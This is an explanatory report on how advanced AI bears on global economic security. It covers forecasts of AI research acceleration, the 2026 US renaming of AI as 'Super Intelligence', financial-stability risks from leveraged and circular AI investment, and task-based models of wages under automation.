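# Governing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence for global economic security

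## What economic security means, and why advanced AI bears on it

Economic security is the ability of a country, or countries together, to maintain income, supply and finance despite shocks and pressure from others. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) affects it in several ways. Companies have invested very large sums in the technology, and their investors expect a return. If it works as its developers hope, it will do much of the work people are now paid to do. The chips and models behind it come from a few firms in a few countries, which gives those countries leverage over others.

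### Three uses of the phrase

In its oldest sense, economic security means that old age or the loss of a job does not leave people without an income. Franklin Roosevelt set up a Committee on Economic Security in 1934 to work out how to give families this security, and its proposals led to the US Social Security Act of 1935.

Governments now more often use "economic security" to mean a nation's resilience to shocks and coercion. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 covers supplies of critical goods, essential infrastructure and sensitive technology. The European Commission's 2023 strategy covers similar areas and adds the risk that another state will use trade ties as a weapon. G7 leaders made economic coercion a theme of their Hiroshima summit the same year. Governments typically fear that a rival or an accident will cut off something the country cannot quickly replace.

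The third sense of economic security, and the main one in what follows, is the stability of the world economy. Economists would call this a shared good, because every country gains from calm markets and open trade whether or not it helps to maintain them. Each is therefore tempted to leave the effort to others. The committee of ministers and central bankers that steers the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in crisis, meant security in this sense when it promised to build resilience and safeguard macroeconomic stability (IMF, 2025). Its next statement, in April 2026, described repeated shocks, less room for governments to respond and weaker cooperation between them. National resilience can work against this shared stability. For example, a government that hoards chips to make its own country safer makes the supply less certain for everyone else.

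Economic security gets mixed up with competitiveness, which is a country's standing relative to others, and military security, which is its protection against force. President Trump combined several of these ideas in a December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". One way to separate them is to ask whether a gain would survive if every country had it. Well-capitalised banks and spare electricity supply would pass that test, but dominance would not.

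### Terms for the technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) defines it more strictly, as AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. This difference matters for wages. People who do work that AI can't do may become scarce and well paid, but if no such work remains, Korinek sees no reason for labour to keep its special place in the economy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from automating AI research to exceeding human experts in every field, and its length determines how much time there is to adapt banks, tax systems and treaties.

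Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. When Korinek wrote, the compute behind the leading models had been doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year. Programmers were also getting about 2.5 times more out of each unit of compute every year, so effective compute grew roughly tenfold annually. Because chips improve far more slowly, most of the growth in raw compute came from spending, which by Korinek's calculation almost tripled each year.

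Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one part of the financial system spread until the whole system stops working properly. For example, a lender that loses money on one borrower sells other assets to raise cash. Those sales push prices down, which leaves firms that never dealt with the borrower short of money too.

### Washington's new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. The order's definition, which Business Today printed in *'AI is like fake news'*, gives SI the same scope as artificial intelligence has in existing law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. The credit-scoring models that banks have used for years can therefore count as SI. The word was already a term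 of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*, so it now covers both this software and a hypothetical system more capable than any human expert.

The order has little immediate legal effect. It changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalty, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, but only Congress can enact it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Congress may not adopt the president's wording.

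Unclear definitions in official texts are a bigger problem. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Under the executive branch's definitions, her ban would cover even spam filters. The bill behind her campaign avoids this problem for its pause on development, which is triggered at 10^25 computing operations in training, but the permanent ban still needs someone to define superintelligence.

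American officials then took the new name abroad. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, Treasury Undersecretary Erin Browne was negotiating to put "super intelligence" into the steering committee's statement. CNA's *US Treasury pushes global partners to rename AI as 'super intelligence'* reports that the United States, which held the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, wanted other countries to adopt the name. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, refused to use it. "I will continue to call it artificial intelligence," he told Reuters, in remarks carried by the Financial Express.

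The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* reports that the members settled on "advanced intelligence technologies" and that the final text did not mention artificial intelligence. The committee's spring 2025 IMF communiqué had used "artificial intelligence". An Arab News opinion column, *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power*, reasonably argues that countries can agree on a broad category more easily than on a definition, and that the plural "technologies" leaves room for quantum computing. But the term is vague, and a bank supervisor would struggle to act on a warning that these technologies "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities" without knowing which systems the ministers had in mind.

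### How capable AI is, and how soon it may go further

By late 2026 AI does a good part of the routine work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) succeed on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varies by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models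 on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. AI is still weaker at work that requires judgment. For another METR study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), staff scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

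There is dispute over how far to trust the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgment. Anthropic's index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real gain. OpenAI's internal tracking suggests a smaller acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a common capability index, compared with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI measured from late 2024. That is a rise of about a sixth, though the periods overlap and the methods may differ.

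A similar argument concerns METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and a smooth line through past results may mislead. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter tasks in real, messy work than benchmark extrapolations predict, and that the gap is widening. He says little about Anthropic because it has not published comparable data. His evidence and METR's therefore come mostly from different companies,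 and both could be right.

Forecasters interpret all this very differently. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which is good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every task. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and gave the top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their individual methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

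These views are recent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the same group's forecasts had barely moved. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up it now infers from METR's report. The shift therefore rests heavily on one document whose best evidence the public cannot see. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely and shares the group's alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

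Older forecasts mostly put AGI further in the future, and they also changed a good deal. Korinek recounts that in the 2010s, AI researchers' median estimate was the second half of this century. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, expected AGI between 2028 and 2043 but said he had little confidence in the range. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected it in about five years. Governments have to plan without knowing which of these forecasts is closest.

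### Talk of AGI as a way to raise money

Some critics doubt that such forecasts are neutral. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that technology leaders and venture capitalists keep the promise of AGI vague and distant so that nobody can test it now, and that this holds investors' attention for much longer than ordinary hype does. He says the same talk makes regulation look obsolete and presents private companies as the rightful stewards of the future. He draws on statements and documents from leading figures in the industry, which are good evidence of how they talk but provide little evidence of how much investment the talk produced.

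The November forecasts fit his theory badly in one respect, because Lifland and colleagues name dates that anyone can check within about a year, and they want companies to pause. The commercial incentive is still clear, since Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic decided what to redact. The renaming is a clearer case of using language for political ends. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes it as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of Americans in one poll preferred stricter guardrails. In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. His post appears in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will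 Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). The announcement is not itself a rule, but if a rule followed, a company selling ordinary chatbots might have to describe its product to shareholders as super intelligence.

### Three conditions

The economist Dani Rodrik has described two possible crises, which the Financial Express reports: heavy job losses if AI delivers the productivity that its backers expect, or a costly financial correction if it does not. A third source of harm is the contest to build it. The chapters that follow keep these conditions apart:

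- AI disappoints: returns fall short of what investors and lenders counted on. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warned in Bangkok that such losses could reach financial markets and the wider economy.
- AI succeeds: it does the work, and the harm comes from that, for instance through lost wages.
- States and firms compete to build it: the harm comes from the rush, through neglected safety, export bans or open conflict, whether or not the technology pays.

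This definition of disappointment depends on financial returns and their timing, so a technology can work and still disappoint. If AGI arrives in 2043, at the far end of Hinton's range, he will have been right about the technology, but someone who made a ten-year loan in 2026 may still have lost everything.

A rival model that is both good and cheap is a harder case. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer borrows $50 billion at 6% to build data centres and expects $10 billion a year in fees. A competitor then releases a model that does the same work at a tenth of the price. The developer has to match that price, so at the same usage its annual fees fall to $1 billion, while it still owes $3 billion a year in interest. Usage would have to triple just to cover the interest, leaving nothing for electricity or repaying the loan.

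The scheme stays usable because it classifies harms rather than events. When a competitor's cheap model undercuts a developer, AI has succeeded for customers but disappointed the developer's creditors, whose loss counts under disappointment because it comes from a shortfall in returns. Workers whose jobs the cheap model takes are harmed by AI's success, and probably sooner than they would have been at the old price. If the competitor's government subsidized the low price to win the market, or the developer's government responds with a ban, the resulting harms belong to the contest.

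The case also shows that Rodrik's two crises can happen at the same time. If AI stalls, creditors lose money, but most people keep their jobs and go on paying tax, so the state has revenue to rescue the banks. With the cheap model, creditors lose just as much, but the government has to deal with those losses while wages and the taxes on them are falling.

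## How markets came to depend on AI's expected success

By late 2026, spending on AI was supporting a good part of the world economy. According to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026), the IMF expected global growth of 3.1% for the year even though war in the Middle East had kept oil above $100 a barrel, and it gave AI investment much of the credit. Optimism about AI had also pushed up share prices. Investors bought those shares, and lenders financed data centres, because they expected large profits.

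Heavy borrowing to fund the AI boom is a newer development. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were paying for the boom mainly with equity (shareholders' money, which they do not have to repay), so a correction need not spread through the financial system. *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*, an article on the Swedish site Realtid, contrasts his remark with the IMF's more worried tone a year later. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this debt now makes up about 31% of the investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe) that non-financial companies issue, up from less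 than 6%.

### How a disappointment would spread

Investors can lose money even if the technology works, as the cheap rival model showed. Fed governor Michael Barr gave the same warning in a November 2026 speech in Milan, quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) had already named tougher competition as a possible trigger in April. By October, the IMF also saw "growing evidence" that AI may not need as much investment as expected, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

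If AI disappointed, share prices would probably move first, because they depend on profits many years ahead. If investors want a return of *r* a year and expect the profit a company pays out to grow by *g* a year forever, they will pay 1/(*r* − *g*) times next year's payout. With *r* at 8% and *g* at 5%, they will pay 33 times. If they lower *g* to 4%, they will pay only 25 times, so the shares lose a quarter of their value even if current sales haven't changed. In November the Fed judged US shares expensive by historical standards. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, notes that their price relative to expected profits had fallen over the year, but only because expected profits had risen. A disappointment would lower those expectations.

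Investors who have borrowed to buy shares then have to sell. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and $300 million of loans, and its lender lets it hold shares worth up to four times its own money. If its $400 million of shares lose 10%, the fund has $360 million of shares and only $60 million of its own money. It can now hold only $240 million of shares, so it must sell $120 million, three times what it lost. Those sales lower the price for every other fund that owns the same shares.

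Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI positions bought largely with loans, and had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral, according to Realtid, which cites the IMF's report. Hedge funds' gross equity positions and loans secured on shares have grown from 10% of advanced economies' GDP in 2024 to about 15%, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026). The Fed's measure of hedge-fund leverage is at its highest since the data began in 2013, and a few funds account for most of that leverage.

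Lenders would respond to the same bad news by charging more or refusing to lend. The richest technology companies could wait for better terms, but weaker borrowers have loans due in 2027–29 that the rating agency Moody's has warned they may struggle to refinance. By mid-November, after a selloff, some lenders were already reluctant to take on more AI risk and companies had shelved some bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

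Much of the weaker debt is outside the banks and the public bond market. A developer can set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own one project, to borrow the money for a data centre. A large technology company signs a long lease on it, and the rent repays the loan. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mostly to mid-sized firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier slices of this debt.

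Some of these lenders were under strain before any AI correction. By April 2026, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had limited withdrawals from private credit funds, which make loans outside the banking system, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans quickly, but investors who need cash may sell other assets instead.

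Banks are involved partly because they lend to these non-bank lenders. In October 2025 the IMF put US and European banks' exposure to non-banks at $4.5 trillion, or 9% of their loan portfolio. About $1.9 trillion of this was credit that banks had promised but non-banks had not yet used. Funds draw on such credit when cash is scarce, so banks would lend more just as their borrowers got weaker. Dnews' *Η σιωπηλή ανάδυση των nonbanks και η επιρροή τους στις διεθνείς αγορές* reports the IMF's estimate that if non-banks drew all of it, capital ratios would fall by more than one percentage point at 10% of US banks and 30% of European banks.

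According to Barr, the wider economy would suffer in two ways. Cancelled data centres would reduce output directly, because investment is part of GDP, and households and companies that had lost wealth would spend less. Lower spending would then reduce the profits of chipmakers and builders, which would give investors another reason to cut their forecasts.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Barr used the term for deals in which hyperscalers (the few companies that own very large data centres and rent out computing power) and chip designers invest in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which then rent or buy computing from the investor.

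A chipmaker can raise its reported profit by investing in a company that spends the money on its chips. In an invented example, a chipmaker pays $10 billion for 5% of an AI developer that has no customers. The developer spends the whole sum on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. Buying shares doesn't count as an expense, so the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit. But nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything, and the chipmaker has $3 billion less cash than when it started. If investors expect the profit to recur and value the company at 20 times its profit, the deal adds $140 billion to its market value.

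A year later the developer still has no customers. It orders no more chips, so the chipmaker loses $10 billion of annual sales. The chipmaker also marks down its shares in the developer from $10 billion to $2 billion. Over the two years it has lost $1 billion on the deal (a $7 billion profit less an $8 billion write-down), and the $140 billion of market value has no basis. If the developer had found customers, the deal would have been an ordinary way to help a young buyer get started. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand is real.

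The IMF examined 14 publicly disclosed deals of this kind since 2023 in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment, mostly by hyperscalers in financially weaker AI companies, and $650 billion of debt. About $320 billion of that debt was associated with the companies receiving the investment, including loans the investors had guaranteed. In return, the investors received commitments for $1.4 trillion in future revenue. That is more than four times the equity, so the recipients will need a great deal of money from customers or new backers to meet their commitments.

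The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk". A lender normally hopes its other assets will hold their value if one customer fails, but here the investor's shares, loans and future sales all depend on the same company. A handful of recipients also account for most of the financing and purchase commitments. The IMF found the investing companies generally sound and did not predict a crisis, but its view has shifted quickly. In April it had noted the growing reliance on circular financing and judged the effect on financial stability "modest currently".

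### Promises that do not count as debt

An off-balance-sheet commitment is an obligation that a company has signed but does not yet have to record as debt under accounting rules. For example, a hyperscaler that agrees in 2026 to rent a data centre from 2028 records nothing until the lease begins, even though the developer may already have borrowed against the promised rent. A take-or-pay contract commits a buyer to pay for a fixed amount of something, such as electricity, even if the buyer doesn't use it all.

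A residual value guarantee is a promise about what an asset will be worth later. Say a chip designer guarantees a lender that a batch of chips will fetch $4 billion in four years. If they fetch only $1 billion, the designer owes the lender $3 billion. Weak demand for AI would lower the resale price and the designer's new sales at the same time, so the guarantee also carries wrong-way risk.

The Fed counted these commitments at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle for its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of contracts and guarantees. By comparison, Barr expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

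The $3 trillion looks less alarming on closer inspection. It is a maximum, and the Fed warned that it is "not directly comparable" with debt, partly because the payments are undiscounted. Twenty annual payments of $1 billion count as $20 billion in this total, but at 5% interest a company could cover them with about $12.5 billion today. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and got $3.18 trillion. Only about $115 billion, or 4%, was guarantees for other companies. Most of the rest was the seven firms' own leases and orders, including $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts at Alphabet. This split is an estimate, since Cape Fear is a small advisory firm and the Fed has not published its own breakdown, but Cape Fear's total is close to the Fed's.

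The companies still owe the money on their own leases and orders if demand is lower than expected. A hyperscaler may end up paying for a 15-year lease on a building it no longer needs.

### Why the official totals differ

Official figures on AI finance run from $100 billion to more than $3 trillion, mainly because they measure different things.

| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $300bn equity, $650bn debt, $1.4tn promised revenue | IMF, in Financial Express | 14 disclosed circular deals since 2023 |
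| Over $100bn | Barr, in Richter | Equity that hyperscalers and chip designers have put into AI developers and cloud start-ups |
| Over $680bn | Fed, in Lichtenberg | Debt issued for advanced computing, by October 2026 |
| Over $1.1tn | Fed, in Lichtenberg | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding |
| Over $3tn | Fed, in Lichtenberg | Maximum off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies |
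| Close to $1tn | Fed, in Lichtenberg | Largest US banks' exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and vehicles, private credit and utilities |

Adding these figures up would count the same project several times. For example, when a bank lends to a private credit fund that finances a data centre, the loan is part of the banks' exposure, while the hyperscaler's lease on the building is part of the $3 trillion. Private loans are also hard to trace, so the $1.1 trillion leaves out an unknown amount.

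The two equity figures are harder to reconcile. The IMF may count money promised as well as money paid, or include other investors in the hyperscalers' deals. The press report *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed survey* (Schroeder, 2026) includes ordinary debt in the $3 trillion, whereas Barr applied that figure only to off-balance-sheet commitments.

In the Fed's September and October survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. But only 23 people responded, so 87% means about 20 people, and some of them had AI-assisted cyberattacks in mind rather than a market fall. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), 52% named a broad correction in risky assets, up from 35%, which is a clearer sign of worry about prices.

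European authorities have similar concerns. The ECB sees little direct danger to euro-area banks from a fall in AI-related assets but thinks losses could reach them through non-banks. Realtid notes that in July the Bank of England pointed to growing leverage in the stock market and rising bond sales by the large AI companies.

The best-known official estimate of how overpriced shares are comes from the IMF and is now a year old. In October 2025, the IMF put shares at about 10% above fair value, compared with 20% before the dot-com crash of 2000, according to Portfolio's *Vészjósló figyelmeztetés* (2025).

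### The IMF's reversal scenario

The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* included a scenario in which AI's productivity gains or profits disappoint, and AI investment and asset prices fall sharply. This lowers world output by 1.1% and US output by 1.8% by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026), on the news site bdnews24. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, said even this was unlikely to reduce growth to the levels of a global recession.

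Financial Express gives much smaller losses from the same *Outlook*: 0.4% for world output, 1.3% for investment and 0.6% for consumption. These figures are hard to reconcile with each other. Investment is roughly a quarter of world output and household consumption is rather more than half, so their falls alone would reduce output by about 0.7%, unless they came in different years or governments spent more. The smaller figures may come from a milder version of the scenario. The 1.1% loss seems the better guide to a sharp correction.

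More than half of that loss would fall outside the United States, since the US produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and its output would fall by 1.8%. Asian hardware makers would be among the most exposed. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), and the IMF had just raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they make AI equipment. Countries that sell no chips could still lose money through their holdings of US shares.

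World trade would also slow. Trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, while total trade grew by 8.3%. Without AI goods, total trade would have grown by 4.6%.

The damage would depend on what else went wrong. In the IMF's separate scenario for a longer oil shock, growth in 2027 is half a percentage point lower. The two scenarios could happen together, since the IMF warned in April that a prolonged war could slow AI investment. Central banks normally cut interest rates in a slump, but they would have less room than usual to do so, because the IMF expected world inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and many central banks had been raising rates.

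### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to their own customers, an earlier form of circular financing. Traffic grew fast, but not fast enough for the companies to repay their loans. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and many lenders lost money even though the boom's backers were right that the internet would be enormous. Later companies put the cable to use.

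The Fed has compared the hyperscalers' investment and borrowing since 2020 with the telecoms companies' from 1995. The hyperscalers have not yet overtaken the telecoms companies but, as Barr put it, "they may do so soon". Strong cash flow from other businesses has paid for much of the hyperscalers' construction, an advantage most of the telecoms companies lacked. That advantage is shrinking as the hyperscalers' free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) falls quickly. Their share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide has risen from less than 1% to 10% since 2024.

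The assets differ too. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. If a creditor repossesses a data centre in 2029, the building and its power connection may be worth more than the chips inside.

The telecoms bust is mildly reassuring about the wider economy, because the US recession of 2001 lasted only eight months. But the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, and it could not easily make such large cuts when inflation is high.

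### How much of the loss the system could absorb

US banks report capital near record levels, which the Federal Reserve's Barr called a "bulwark against spillovers". He was less worried about direct losses because debt still funds a limited part of the AI boom, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He was more concerned about borrowing in the stock market, where a sharp fall could force funds to sell and deepen one another's losses. A repeat of 2008, when banks came close to failing, therefore looks less likely than heavy losses for shareholders and private lenders.

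The largest technology companies could also take some of the losses, because the Fed noted that their guarantees and leases may require them to pay when a project fails, instead of weaker firms or their lenders. According to the Fed, this makes their real exposure "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest. These losses would leave them with less to invest. If Microsoft and Alphabet honoured every commitment and cancelled their next round of data centres, their creditors would be safe, but builders and chipmakers would still lose the orders. Much of the damage in the IMF's scenario could happen this way even if no bank failed.

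Despite the official warnings, AI investment could still pay off. Barr acknowledged that demand may grow enough to use all the capacity companies are now building "and then some". In January 2026 the IMF estimated that wider use of AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. At 0.4 points a year, three years of gains would slightly exceed the 1.1% loss in the reversal scenario.

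AI's expected gains are a good reason not to suppress investment in it. But they do little for a pension fund whose bonds default, because they may go mostly to AI's users, or to developers that buy data centres cheaply after the first owners fail. The case for limiting leverage therefore doesn't depend on pessimism about the technology.

### What supervisors can do

Macroprudential tools are rules that protect the financial system as a whole rather than individual firms. Most of them work through banks. Bentzien (2026) reports in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* that the IMF has proposed capital and concentration requirements for banks' lending to AI and to non-banks. With a higher capital requirement, a bank might have to use $12 of its shareholders' money, instead of $8, for every $100 it lends to data centres. A concentration limit caps a bank's lending to any one group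 of connected borrowers. The boundary of such a group is not obvious when a developer, its landlord and its chip supplier all depend on one another.

Supervisors can also test how banks would cope if AI fell short of expectations. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in November that Fed staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. A useful test would assume that funds drew all their credit lines while share prices fell and guarantors had to pay.

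Hedge funds are harder to reach, but they borrow from banks, and supervisors can press banks to demand more collateral from them. The Fed also sets the minimum down payment for investors who buy US shares with borrowed money, which has been 50% since 1974. Funds can avoid this rule by using derivatives, as the investment firm Archegos did before it collapsed in 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. The timing of higher collateral demands also matters, because they slow borrowing in a boom but force more sales in a crash.

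Regulators have the least direct power over the rest of the non-bank sector, which holds about half of the world's financial assets. Insurers generally face strict oversight, but in the United States it comes from individual states. The Securities and Exchange Commission collects data from private fund managers but does not cap the funds' borrowing. If a non-bank's failure could threaten the financial system, a council of US regulators can place it under the Fed's supervision, but the council must make the case for each company separately. In October 2025 the IMF found that regulators still lacked important information about some non-banks' assets, borrowing and access to cash. The ECB wants rules for non-banks that account for risks to the whole financial system.

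In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at an Ohio data-centre campus where OpenAI is to be a tenant. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or failed to cure a default. A bank would have to hold capital against such a guarantee, but bank rules do not apply to chip designers, so Nvidia only has to disclose it.

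## What very fast growth would do to wages, interest rates and asset prices

If AI succeeds, the world as a whole will be richer. But even if no AI company fails, people who live on their wages and people who have made decades-long loans at today's interest rates could lose heavily.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Economists often study automation with a task-based model, which divides all work into small tasks, some of which machines can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a frontier, which moves up the ranking as technology improves.

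The tasks depend on one another. A law firm that can draft contracts in seconds still needs someone to negotiate them, so extra drafting is worth little without extra negotiation. With the degree of dependence that Korinek and Suh assume in their simulations, output is

*Y* = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*)

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and *A* is the general level of productivity. The formula holds while there are enough machines for all the tasks they can do. When there aren't, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and employers will pay them only what a machine doing that work would cost.

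The table applies the formula to an economy with a fixed stock of 4.6 units of machinery per worker, Korinek and Suh's starting value. Output and wages both start at 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share (workers' part of income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 82% |
| 58% | 122 | 105 | 71% |
| 70% | 155 | 86 | 46% |
| 80% | 170 | 46 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 170 | 37 | 18% |

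Workers gain at first because they can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, while machines supply more of everything else. Once machines can do more than 58% of tasks, wages fall because displaced workers crowd into so few remaining tasks that each additional worker adds less output than the last. Wages are lowest when machines can do 82% of tasks.

In practice, companies would respond by building more machines, which would make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. With their figures, if machines learn to do 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year indefinitely. Faster automation is even better for workers, up to a rate of about 9% of remaining tasks a year. If automation exceeds 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

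Their AGI scenarios are on the wrong side of that line. In the baseline scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but begin recovering around year nine, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce by comparison.

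The 18% growth figure is much less certain than the pattern of wages. It depends on the assumption that each unit of capital produces half its own value every year. If each unit produced 30% of its value instead, the same model would give growth of 8%.

The model also has a single household that owns all the machines and supplies all the labor, so the household gets richer even as its wages collapse. But many real people own little besides their ability to work. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slower automation would also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

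### What could hold growth down

Many economists doubt that growth would get anywhere near 18%, because the tasks that still need people would limit total output. Korinek and Suh's own formula illustrates this. If machines could do about 61% of tasks and their supply became infinite, but they learned no new tasks, output would see a one-time rise of only 52%. Further growth would have to come from automating more tasks.

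Physical and organisational limits also matter. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a December 2025 workshop, lists electricity supply, work that requires someone to be physically present, and the difficulty of reorganising companies. The note describes research by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu that divides the economy into an "intelligence" sector, whose work can be done remotely, and a physical sector. As AI pushes people from the first sector into the second, wages may rise at first, then fall if too many people have to share the same buildings and equipment.

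Bottlenecks can help or hurt workers, depending on what is scarce. A task that only people can do keeps labour valuable, but a shortage of land or minerals slows growth and hurts wages. Even in Korinek and Suh's mildest scenario, where wages otherwise grow forever, wages peaked after about ten years when they assumed that a resource in fixed supply receives 10% of national income.

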